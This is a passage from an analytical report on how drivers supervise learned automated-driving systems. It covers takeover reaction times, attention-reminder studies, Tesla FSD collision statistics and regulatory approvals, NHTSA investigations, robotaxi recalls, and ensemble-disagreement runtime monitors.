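Real reaction times vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, gives an average of 1.14 seconds for takeovers reported by four manufacturers and 2.72 seconds for 520 cases from the research literature. In the literature, the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how long a driver can wait when the obstacle is 40 metres ahead.

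| Speed | Reaction time 1.14 s | Reaction time 1.5 s | Reaction time 2.72 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 3.1 s | 2.7 s | 1.5 s |
| 50 km/h | 0.7 s | 0.4 s | Too late |
| 60 km/h | 0.1 s | Too late | Too late |
| 70 km/h | Too late | Too late | Too late |

With these three reaction times, a driver who responds as soon as an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead can stop in time from at most 61, 55 and 41 km/h. Above those speeds, braking only softens the impact. With more distance, a driver can wait even at higher speeds. At 100 km/h, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds who sees a stationary queue 200 metres ahead can wait 3.7 seconds and still stop in time.

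A driver can steer around an object even when it is too late to brake. Moving two metres sideways at a lateral acceleration of 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. On the Volvo track, 49 of the 55 drivers who avoided the object did so without braking, but they had no other traffic beside them.

A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake may not find out in time. A car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so a system that works perfectly can start to brake 32 metres from the obstacle. The driver has to decide to brake at 34.6 metres, when a car that is about to brake still behaves exactly like one that has missed the hazard.

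Drivers have even less chance of correcting the car when it brakes hard for a false hazard. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car loses 38 km/h in the 1.5 seconds the driver takes to react, and a lorry close behind may already have hit it.

### Failures with and without a takeover request

Researchers call a failure silent if the car gives no warning, unlike one it announces with a takeover request. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) repeated the stationary-car scene with 48 other drivers. Thirty-three of them rode in a car that seemed to drive itself and could read or use a phone until it asked them to take over. The other 15 used adaptive cruise control and steered the car themselves.

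| Driving mode | Warning | Drivers | Drivers who hit the stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 assistance (2021 analysis) | None | 30 | 8 |
| Adaptive cruise control | None | 15 | 0 |
| Automated driving | Request 9 seconds ahead | 17 | 0 |
| Automated driving | Request 18 seconds ahead | 16 | 0 |

Drivers who had been free to look away therefore crashed less often than drivers who had been supervising. If the 33 drivers in the first group had shared the Level 2 drivers' 27 percent risk, the chance that none of them would crash would be less than one in 25,000, though their true risk could still be as high as 9 percent. The same calculation for the 15 cruise-control drivers gives a chance of about 1 percent, so continuing to steer may also have protected them.

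The request gave drivers time and made it clear who was driving. They had to press two buttons to switch off the automation, and a voice then said, "Drive the car." After that, they had no reason to expect the car to avoid the obstacle.

A driver assistance system cannot ask the driver to take over because of a hazard it has missed, and when it does ask, the request may come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports that, in tests of two real cars in situations beyond their limits, the cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane.

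Takeover requests also draw drivers' eyes away from the road. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) describes a public-road experiment with 30 drivers, most of whom looked first at the instrument panel after a request. Their attention to the road took 15 seconds to return to its normal level, and some switched off the automation without first looking ahead. The absence of crashes with nine seconds' notice therefore does not show that three seconds would be enough.

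Drivers also make less use of extra time after a silent failure than after a takeover request. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, made a simulated car drift out of its lane in a bend at different rates. Drivers usually corrected the drift, and left the road in only 0.25 percent of trials. For each extra second available, they took 0.64 seconds longer to respond, so their safety margin grew by only 0.36 seconds. According to a literature review cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, an extra second before a conflict lengthens the response to a takeover request by 0.27 seconds. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but a slow drift is hard to notice, whereas a request is equally clear however much time remains.

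About 61 percent of the variation in Mole and colleagues' results was between responses by the same driver, so a carmaker could not remove it by excluding slow drivers. Listening for particular letters during the drive reduced the safety margin by a further 0.1 seconds on average, even though the task left the drivers' eyes free.

Drivers respond sooner to failures they can see coming. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to identify predictable failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over earlier when a failure was predictable than when it was not. A carmaker can teach drivers that a system struggles with faded lane markings, for example, but teaching them to anticipate a world model's mispredictions is much harder, because these may depend on gaps in its training data that nobody has identified.

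### Do uncertainty cues speed up takeovers?

A car can also signal that it may be near its limits and leave the decision to the driver. Louw et al. (2016) used such an "uncertainty alert" in a simulator study with 75 drivers, who had to judge for themselves whether to take over. In the two 2013 experiments from the previous section, drivers took over earlier or faster when they had such cues. The cues help only if the system detects its own uncertainty. A world model trained on data with almost no crashes may predict with high confidence that no crash will happen, and the driver then gets no cue when one is most needed.

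In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested displays that reveal errors even when the system has not recognised them. In a simulator, 48 drivers each experienced six silent failures, such as one in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. The windscreen showed boxes around detected objects, the planned path, both or neither. In a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the path ran into the hazard, or both.

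Drivers took over in about 85 percent of the recorded events, with an average lead time of 1.1 seconds. The displays had no significant direct effect on whether or how early drivers took over. The conditions had a much larger effect on lead time, which was about 1.1 seconds shorter when the hazard was initially hidden and about 0.6 seconds shorter at night.

Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the system about 16 points more than those without a display, and those who saw both the path and the boxes trusted it about 21 points more, on a scale where answers ranged from 0 to 91. This extra trust looks more like overtrust, since the system had failed in all six events, though Wang and colleagues present it as an advantage of showing the car's intentions. The boxes alone improved drivers' awareness of the situation without significantly raising trust. Aware drivers were more likely to take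 over, and further analysis suggested that the displays could help indirectly by improving awareness.

The experiment had only 12 drivers per display and, by the researchers' calculation, a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a useful one. The researchers also counted a takeover as successful once the driver turned the wheel by 10 degrees or pressed the brake by a tenth of its travel, and then skipped the rest of the event, so the results do not show how many drivers would have avoided the collision. At 50 km/h, a car needs to be braking at full force about one second before impact to stop in time.

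### A month of attention reminders

Half an hour on a test track is too short to show how drivers' supervision changes as they get used to a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports the results.

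Fourteen people with no previous experience of Level 2 systems drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car checked their attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel. It issued 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles, and roughly half of them came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended with the car locking the driver out of the system, 12 times for the same person.

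Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose 26 percent and the rate of escalations fell 64 percent. Around the time of the warnings, drivers looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. They had learned how long they could ignore the warnings and what would stop the alarm, so the fall in escalations did not show that they had become more attentive.

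The other study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed 29 drivers of a 2017 Volvo S90 for a month. The car's assistance required hands on the wheel. Drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the assistance on than without it. Two groups of ten were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first, while a third group of nine was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout. The third group had newer software with updated reminders, but the researchers had also recruited people for it who drove a lot on highways, so the study cannot show whether the update helped.

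How a system responds when drivers steer may also affect whether they step in. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers used to a system that switches off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers used to one that lets them share the steering. The drivers were not randomly assigned their cars, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

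*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study with 24 drivers in which the automation steered towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect. The more the driver and the automation pulled the wheel in different directions, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers also said that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control. A system that resists the driver's correction could therefore delay it when the driver has little time to act.

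### Is attention enough?

Some evidence suggests that monitoring keeps drivers able to intervene. Of the 21 drivers who crashed on the Volvo track, 70 percent had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour, according to an analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues summarise. They also cite an experiment in which requiring drivers who ignored reminders to put their hands on the wheel led to more successful corrections when the car drifted out of its lane. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during a two-second glance at a phone, far more than the 5.4 metres the driver had to spare in the example above.

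But drivers can watch the road and still fail to respond. On the Volvo track, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, yet 28 percent crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel hit the object, compared with 12 of the 46 who were not. These numbers are too small to rule out a benefit. The requirement could have reduced the crash rate by up to about 17 percentage points or raised it by up to 25.

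The two findings are compatible, because a driver may miss the hazard by looking away, or may see it and still leave it to the car. A driver monitoring system can detect that a driver is looking away, but not that a driver watching the road is leaving the hazard to the car. In the last two seconds, all but one of the 76 drivers looked at the road without interruption, so a camera would have rated at least 20 of the 21 who crashed as attentive. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system needs an active driver.

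### Staged hazards and real takeovers

The 28 percent measures $P(F \mid M, W)$, the probability that the driver fails to correct a wrong manoeuvre, in a single staged scene. It may be too high or too low for ordinary driving. The participants were all Volvo employees, the obstacle was a balloon car or a bag, and a test leader sat in the back. Some drivers may have assumed that the researchers would not let them have a real accident, while others may have paid more attention than usual because they knew somebody was watching.

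In the simulator studies by Mole, George, Wang and their colleagues, the automation failed repeatedly, and George and colleagues warned participants in advance that it might cause collisions. A driver whose car has handled every junction for six months is unlikely to be as ready to intervene. On the other hand, Pipkorn notes that simulators may exaggerate poor responses, because people feel less at risk and lack the motion cues of a real car.

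Recordings of real drives avoid the staging of experiments. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) reviewed 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 driving, recorded with openpilot-based equipment in cars that used either openpilot or the manufacturer's own system. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off, which means many acted on their own judgement. Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car closed in on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted, which fits the idea that drivers react to how fast an object grows in their view.

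Taking over did not end the danger at once. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of them, the lowest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. The 0.4 seconds in the worked example is therefore optimistic, because it assumes full braking as soon as the driver reacts. The recordings also omit drivers who should have taken over but did not, and were lucky.

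## Records of cars in use: fleet statistics, investigations and recalls

On public roads, ordinary drivers encounter real hazards and unstaged failures. Carmakers and authorities keep collision statistics and records of complaints, investigations and recalls. These records mostly cover the outcome, the last of the five stages, and include a little information about the driver's response.

The most detailed records concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that Tesla now sells in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. A neural network drives the car using eight cameras while the driver supervises. In its safety evidence, Tesla says the network learned to imitate good human driving, but does not mention a world model. The figures show how drivers fare with a learned system, but they may fare differently with one that plans by prediction. The recalls discussed below involve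 driverless cars.

### Collisions per million miles

Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, compares collisions in North America from January to October 2025 between Teslas driven with FSD on and Teslas driven manually. The manually driven cars had active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla calls a collision major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once. A minor collision sets off no restraint but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.

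Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. That window seems long enough to include most crashes after a late takeover, since drivers who braked in Wang and Zhou's recordings came closest to the car ahead about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

The incidence rate ratio (IRR) is the collision rate with FSD divided by the rate without it. For $c$ collisions in $m$ million miles,

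$$\text{IRR} = \frac{c_{\text{FSD}}/m_{\text{FSD}}}{c_{\text{manual}}/m_{\text{manual}}}$$

An IRR of 0.31 means 69 percent fewer collisions per mile. The 95 percent confidence interval depends on the number of collisions:

$$\ln \text{IRR} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{c_{\text{FSD}}} + \frac{1}{c_{\text{manual}}}}$$

On arterials, the main through roads, cars using FSD had 29 major collisions in 201 million miles, and manually driven cars had 1,153 in 2,511 million miles. The FSD rate was therefore about 0.31 times the manual rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.45. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of FSD collisions.

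| Road type | Major collisions with FSD | Rate per million miles, FSD | Rate, manual, North America | IRR | Rate, manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 | 0.117 |
| Arterials | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 | 0.252 |
| Urban collectors (busier local streets) | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 | 0.454 |
| Local access streets | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.619 |

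Major collisions were 40 to 69 percent less frequent with FSD, and minor ones 48 to 59 percent less frequent. Tesla also reports reductions of 71 to 90 percent against its older cars without active safety features, but much of that gap is not due to FSD, because people driving the newer cars manually already had 49 to 67 percent fewer major collisions than people driving the older ones.

The last column, which matters for European approval, shows that Tesla drivers in Europe have far fewer major collisions per mile than those in North America. Compared with the European rates, FSD's North American record is no better on highways and about the same on local access streets, but better on the other two road types. This comparison puts FSD at a disadvantage because its record comes from more dangerous roads. Even so, the 40 to 69 percent figures cannot serve as a forecast for Europe.

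These figures may omit some of the crashes most relevant to missed hazards. If a 1,900-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the car slows by only about 2 km/h. That is far below the threshold for a minor collision, so the crash counts only if a restraint fires. The same rule applies to manual driving, so it does not necessarily favour FSD, but the ratio is weak evidence about crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

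Averages over ten months also combine several software versions. In October 2025, around the time Tesla moved from version 13 to version 14, cars using FSD had 15 major collisions in 13 million miles on local access streets, or 1.16 per million miles. This was more than double the rate of the previous quarter and slightly above the manual rate. The increase may well be chance, because Tesla reports dozens of such quarterly figures and some will stand out. On arterials, cars using FSD had only one major collision in nearly 30 million miles that month. With so few collisions, an update that doubled the risk on one type of street could go unnoticed for months.

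### When drivers switch it on

Drivers decide when to use FSD, and they may choose the easier trips. Tesla's data show this for road type, with 63 percent of FSD miles on highways compared with 46 percent of manual miles. Across all roads, cars using FSD had 61 percent fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven cars, but the difference would have been 49 percent if the manually driven cars had covered the same mix of roads.

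Tesla states that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that the results are associations rather than causal estimates. These factors could matter a great deal. Suppose that driving in heavy rain or dense traffic carries four times the usual collision risk, with or without FSD. If 30 percent of manual miles but only 5 percent of FSD miles fall in such conditions, the IRR is

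$$\frac{0.95 + 0.05 \times 4}{0.70 + 0.30 \times 4} \approx 0.61$$

and the system appears 39 percent safer without preventing a single collision.

The same reasoning explains the 69 percent gap on arterials less well. Even if drivers never used FSD in difficult conditions, nearly three-quarters of manual miles would have to fall in such conditions to produce that gap. Either difficult conditions are much more dangerous than assumed, or FSD and its drivers together avoid some collisions on arterials. Selection can also make FSD look worse, for instance if people switch it on because they are tired.

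One of Tesla's comparisons seems to overstate the advantage of FSD. During highway lane changes, cars using FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million manoeuvres, while manually driven cars had 528 in 106 million, a rate about a hundred times higher. Across all highway driving, the manual rate of minor collisions was only about twice the FSD rate. The two groups of lane changes probably differ in more than who was steering. People may change lanes manually to avoid a hazard, or take over from FSD during a lane change that is going wrong. Tesla did limit this comparison to cars with the same hardware whose owners had enabled FSD, which removes some differences between cars and owners.

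The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, is sceptical and has asked the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, to publish its evidence (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). ETSC cited US research from 2024 that found no convincing safety benefit from assisted driving beyond that of crash avoidance features. Tesla's main comparison addresses this point, because the manually driven cars had those features too, but it does not control for selection. In a letter, US Senator Markey cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind Tesla's public safety claims weak and misleading (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

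### Zero collisions and the rule of three

Tesla's trained test drivers covered more than 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries, with no collision that Tesla attributes to the system. (Elsewhere in the same document, Tesla gives 993,940 miles.)

Zero collisions do not mean zero risk. If collisions happen at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of none is

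$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 793,000 miles, it gives 3.8 collisions per million miles, and for the larger figure about 3.0.

On a similar mix of roads, Tesla customers driving by hand in Europe have about one major or minor collision per million miles. The test result of no collisions in 793,000 miles is compatible with a rate more than three times as high, and customers driving by hand would cover that distance without a collision about 44 percent of the time. The lack of collisions also reflects the test drivers as much as the software, because test drivers covered almost two million miles in Europe by hand to collect training data, again without a collision.

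Tesla's engineers also compared rates of automatic emergency braking, which happens often enough to allow comparisons over fewer miles. In North America, it activated 73 to 84 percent less often with FSD than in manual driving. Tesla's summary reports a reduction of 77 to 97 percent for Europe, but the detailed results show a 70 percent reduction on urban collector roads and a slight increase on local access streets. The increase is very uncertain because it is based on 37 activations in 54,000 miles.

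Fewer emergency brake activations indicate safer driving only if the emergency braking system detects the danger. Glare that hides a car from the cameras FSD uses may also hide it from the emergency braking system, in which case the missed hazard would not appear in the activation count.

### Six difficult routes

Tesla also laid out routes with many roundabouts, crossings, cyclists and trams in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. A test passed if FSD handled one such feature without the safety driver stepping in, and failed if the driver had to step in for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. Of 233,021 tests, 2,267 (about 1 percent) failed, and Tesla classed none of the events as safety-critical.

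Each drive included about 380 tests, so even a 99 percent pass rate meant an average of 3.7 failed tests per drive. The test drivers completed 611 drives, covering nearly 23,000 kilometres. If each failure was a separate intervention, a driver stepped in about every 10 kilometres, or every 19 minutes. The actual rate could be lower, because one intervention may count as two failures at an intersection with a traffic light, or higher, because Tesla left out interventions away from the predefined features. The routes were deliberately difficult, so ordinary trips should need fewer interventions.

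The failure rate varied by road feature. Drivers intervened at 7 percent of stop signs and 6 percent of highway exits, but at none of 1,181 places where the car had to yield to a tram. Tesla's confidence intervals treat all the tests as independent, although the cars passed the same places repeatedly. The hundredth pass through one roundabout in Rome adds very little information about a roundabout in Lyon. The six routes probably contain only two or three thousand distinct features, so the results are less certain than they would be with 233,021 independent tests.

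The trained drivers supervising the system knew that their job was to find faults, and they corrected every failure before it became safety-critical by Tesla's definition. On the Volvo track, however, 28 percent of drivers who had got used to a reliable system hit the object in front of them.

### The Dutch roads

Customers in the Netherlands could use FSD from April 2026, after RDW granted provisional approval. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that, by mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with no "relevant incidents". By the rule of three, the true rate of such incidents could still be as high as one per 8 million kilometres.

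RDW does not explain what makes an incident relevant, and that affects the result far more than the statistics do. At its North American collision rates, FSD would have about 3 major and 9 minor collisions in 24 million kilometres. Adjusting for safer European roads lowers the total to about 7, and the chance of having none would then be around one in a thousand. Either FSD has done far better in the Netherlands than expected from Tesla's own data, or RDW leaves out some collisions, such as those that other drivers caused. The second explanation seems much more likely. The limit of one per 8 million kilometres therefore applies only to the incidents that RDW counts.

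The record is also very short. On average, each car had covered only about 600 kilometres with FSD, which is hardly enough for its driver to stop expecting mistakes. Tesla sends RDW monthly reports instead of the usual annual ones, so a later rise in incidents could show up fairly soon, if the definition of a relevant incident covers them.

### Were the drivers paying attention?

Tesla presents several figures to show that drivers stay attentive:

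- In 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America, the car had warned the driver about attention in the preceding seven seconds in only 2.5 percent of cases.
- In 28,307 lane changes by Tesla's engineering vehicles in Europe, drivers checked a mirror, a side window or the screen at least as often with FSD as without it. Before moving right, 92 percent did so with FSD and 81 percent without.
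- On North American highways, the driver monitoring system recorded 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD and 1.34 in manual driving.

Tesla concludes from the lane changes in Europe that supervising the system makes drivers more attentive. But those drivers were trained, and looking at the screen counted as a safety check, so a driver could pass the check without seeing the neighbouring lane.

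The warnings depend on what the monitoring system can detect. In the month-long IIHS study, drivers learned how to keep a Tesla from escalating its warnings and did other things while driving more often. Lane changes that the car started shortly after warning its driver were only 2.5 percent of the 513 million, but that is still about 13 million.

The lower fatigue rate could be real, since FSD takes over much of the work. But drivers may also use FSD on different trips, and if the detector relies partly on how a person steers, it has less information when the car is steering. None of these figures can identify the drivers who worried Victor and colleagues most, those who watch the hazard and leave the car to deal with it.

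### Crashes in poor visibility

Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated FSD crashes in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD is supposed to detect when its cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect the conditions or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's replies, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

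These are missed hazards in a Level 2 system with ordinary drivers, and most of them were nearly silent. Low sun can also dazzle the driver, so driver and system failures are not independent. In the notation from the first section, $P(F \mid M, W)$ is probably higher in glare than in clear weather, when the driver can see what the camera misses.

Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened and began working on a better detection system the next day, 28 June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

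The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes in the same way, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) asked why Tesla had submitted crash reports late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The collision data for European approval went through months of checks with RDW, which should have reduced such errors.

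In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the step that usually precedes a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether FSD can detect poor visibility and alert drivers early enough for them to respond. In July, the agency wrote to Tesla that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to intervene (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked how Tesla defines "regressions", a term the company often uses in its internal documents as a measure of system performance.

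In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation into traffic violations with FSD on, such as running red lights and entering the opposing lane. At the time, it counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), from that December, cites 80 complaints and reports, some of which may describe the same event. The agency is also asking whether FSD shows drivers what it is about to do clearly and early enough for them to intervene. These are allegations, and NHTSA has not yet found a defect.

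The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, has completed an investigation of two fatal crashes in 2024 involving a different system, Ford's hands-free BlueCruise. According to ETSC's letter, the board concluded that drivers' overreliance on the system had contributed to both. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* points out that Europe has no equivalent body, so a similar crash there might receive no comparable public analysis.

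### Braking for nothing

Drivers have reported false hazard detections far more often than missed hazards, but the false detections have caused far less harm. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation of 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. It covers adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and FSD. Excluding duplicates, NHTSA and Tesla had about 25,900 reports, roughly one for every 27 cars.

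Drivers typically described their speed dropping by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in the lane. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. A drop of 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, roughly half of full braking. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

NHTSA identified no collisions, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of at most one collision per 8,600 reported incidents. The true rate is probably lower, because drivers would be more likely to report an incident if their car had caused a crash. Most of the braking in these complaints was milder than in the earlier example of a lorry close behind.

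Complaints to NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla's software change in early 2022 probably helped, but complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake unnecessarily. Complaints rose when the investigation and a recall made the news, and owners may stop complaining once they get used to the fault or stop using the system. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that it had not ruled out a defect.

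Tesla's newer data allow a rough check on how often FSD brakes needlessly. On North American highways in the summer of 2025, cars using FSD braked harder than 3 metres per second squared 0.77 times per 1,000 miles, compared with 1.85 times in manual driving. FSD therefore can't often brake that hard without reason on those highways. The figure excludes milder needless braking, such as losing 10 mph over three seconds, a deceleration of only 1.5 metres per second squared.

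NHTSA noted that some of the complaint data coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This is consistent with a perception error, such as mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. However, the driver would feel the same jolt if the system identified the shadow correctly but wrongly predicted that something in it would move into the lane.

### Recalls for wrong predictions

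Companies that run driverless cars have sometimes attributed recalls to wrong predictions. In March 2023, a car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, drove into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. The software had detected both halves of the bus, but the rear half then blocked its view of the front. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the hidden front half and braked too late when the rear half slowed. Cruise updated the software in 300 cars.

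Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled 270 cars in 2025 after a collision in Las Vegas. Another car was approaching the road from the side. The Zoox software predicted that the car would pull out and steered right to make room. The other car stopped at the edge of the road instead, and the robotaxi hit it despite braking hard.

Both errors are mispredictions in the sense used here, although neither company attributed its crash to a world model. The Zoox software reacted to a false hazard and missed a real one. It tried to avoid a car that was not going to be in its lane, and steered towards where the car actually was.

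These cars had no driver whose reactions could complicate the account. For the same reason, the cases show less about Level 2 cars, where a driver might have braked for the bus or might equally have trusted the car to brake. Recalls also do not show how common wrong predictions are, because a company usually investigates only after something has gone wrong.

Even a recall notice may not identify the cause of a fault. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driverless cars because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways. A column on the Chinese site DoNews points out that the car may fail to recognise the closure, which is a perception error, or may recognise it but give priority to avoiding something else, which is a planning error. The column also mentions an earlier Cruise recall of nearly 1,200 cars that braked too hard after misjudging a risk, sometimes causing collisions.

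### Which part failed?

Collision statistics record that a crash happened with the system on, but do not distinguish between possible causes. If a Level 2 car runs into a stationary lorry in low sun, for example, the cameras may not have registered the lorry, the world model may have predicted that it would drive off, or the planner may have given the collision too little weight. The driver may have been looking at a phone, or may have seen the lorry and waited for the car to brake.

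Whether driver assistance was on during a crash is sometimes uncertain. In June 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Tesla crashed into a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Only data from the car can establish whether the system was on and whether the driver pressed a pedal.

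In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of what an investigator needs. For each crash, the agency wants a timeline, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation, of what the system perceived, planned and showed the driver, whether it classified the driver as attentive, and what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. Tesla must also assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. NHTSA also requests video and recordings of the car's display, and the July 2026 letter adds a picture of the planned path with the road users around it.

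| What the investigator wants to know | Data that would tell |
|---|---|
| Did the system detect the lorry? | Detected objects with their positions, next to the raw video |
| Did it predict the lorry's movement wrongly? | The imagined futures and their probabilities, next to what happened |
| Did it choose badly despite a good prediction? | The candidate plans and their scores |
| Did the driver have a chance to notice? | What the screen showed, and the time of each alert |
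| Was the driver watching? | Gaze, hand position and cabin video |
| Who was in control at impact? | System status and pedal and steering inputs, with exact times |
| Did an update introduce the fault? | The software version, and a replay of the same scene on the previous one |

The December timeline does not include the predicted movements of other road users. An investigator can therefore tell that FSD detected a lorry and planned to keep going, but not whether it predicted that the lorry would move.

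Compact predictions would take little storage space. The positions of 20 road users at 30 future moments take about 5 kilobytes, so half a minute of such predictions, at ten a second, needs about 1.5 megabytes. Keeping all 216 futures that NIO's figure implies would take about 300 megabytes, and storing them as video would take far more. If a network turns images straight into pedal commands, there may be no prediction to store. Engineers would then have to save the complete sensor data and the exact software version, change the scene in a replay, and see what makes the car brake.

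Logs don't record what the driver expected the car to do. Researchers on the Volvo track could ask people afterwards, but that may be impossible after a fatal crash, and a surviving driver who faces prosecution has reason to blame the car.

Even perfect crash data would not show how often drivers fail to correct a missed hazard, because they leave out the times when drivers succeed. Suppose investigators trace ten crashes to a missed hazard that the driver did not correct. The failure rate would be 10 percent if drivers intervened in time on 90 other occasions, but only 1 percent if they did so on 990. To distinguish between these cases, a carmaker would have to save the same data for takeovers that ended well and for a random sample of drives in which nothing seemed to happen.

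## Checks that run while the car drives

A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs while the car drives. It has to detect mispredictions by the learned software early enough to warn the driver, or to limit or override the software, before a crash. A monitor can miss hazards, raise false alarms, or raise an alarm too late to help.

The evidence covers the first two stages, the prediction and the manoeuvre. It comes from robots, simulated and miniature cars, and recorded traffic. None of these experiments included a supervising driver.

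### When several networks agree on the wrong future

Many world models output a prediction without indicating how reliable it is. Engineers can estimate reliability by training several networks for the same task, each from a different random start and often on a different sample of the data. In the car, all the networks predict the next state from the same images and planned action. Zidan and colleagues explain that engineers take high disagreement between the predictions as a sign that the model is extrapolating beyond its training data. The planner can then reject the plan, slow down or alert the driver.

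Low disagreement is much weaker evidence that a prediction is right. Let $\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_M$ be the predictions, $\bar s$ their mean and $s$ what really happens. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \|\hat s_i - s\|^2}_{\text{average error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \|\hat s_i - \bar s\|^2}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\|\bar s - s\|^2}_{\text{shared error}}$$

The monitor can measure only how much the networks disagree. Suppose three networks predict that a pedestrian will be 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres from the middle of the car's path, but she steps into the middle of the path. The variance of the predictions is then less than 0.2 percent of their average squared error. As explained earlier, networks trained on the same recordings are likely to share such errors.

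Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested three such networks on a simulated robot that pushes a block. When they made the floor slippery partway through a run, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal size, but disagreement between the networks fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of unchanged runs went off in only 2 percent of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement by 13 percent, more than any physical change did.

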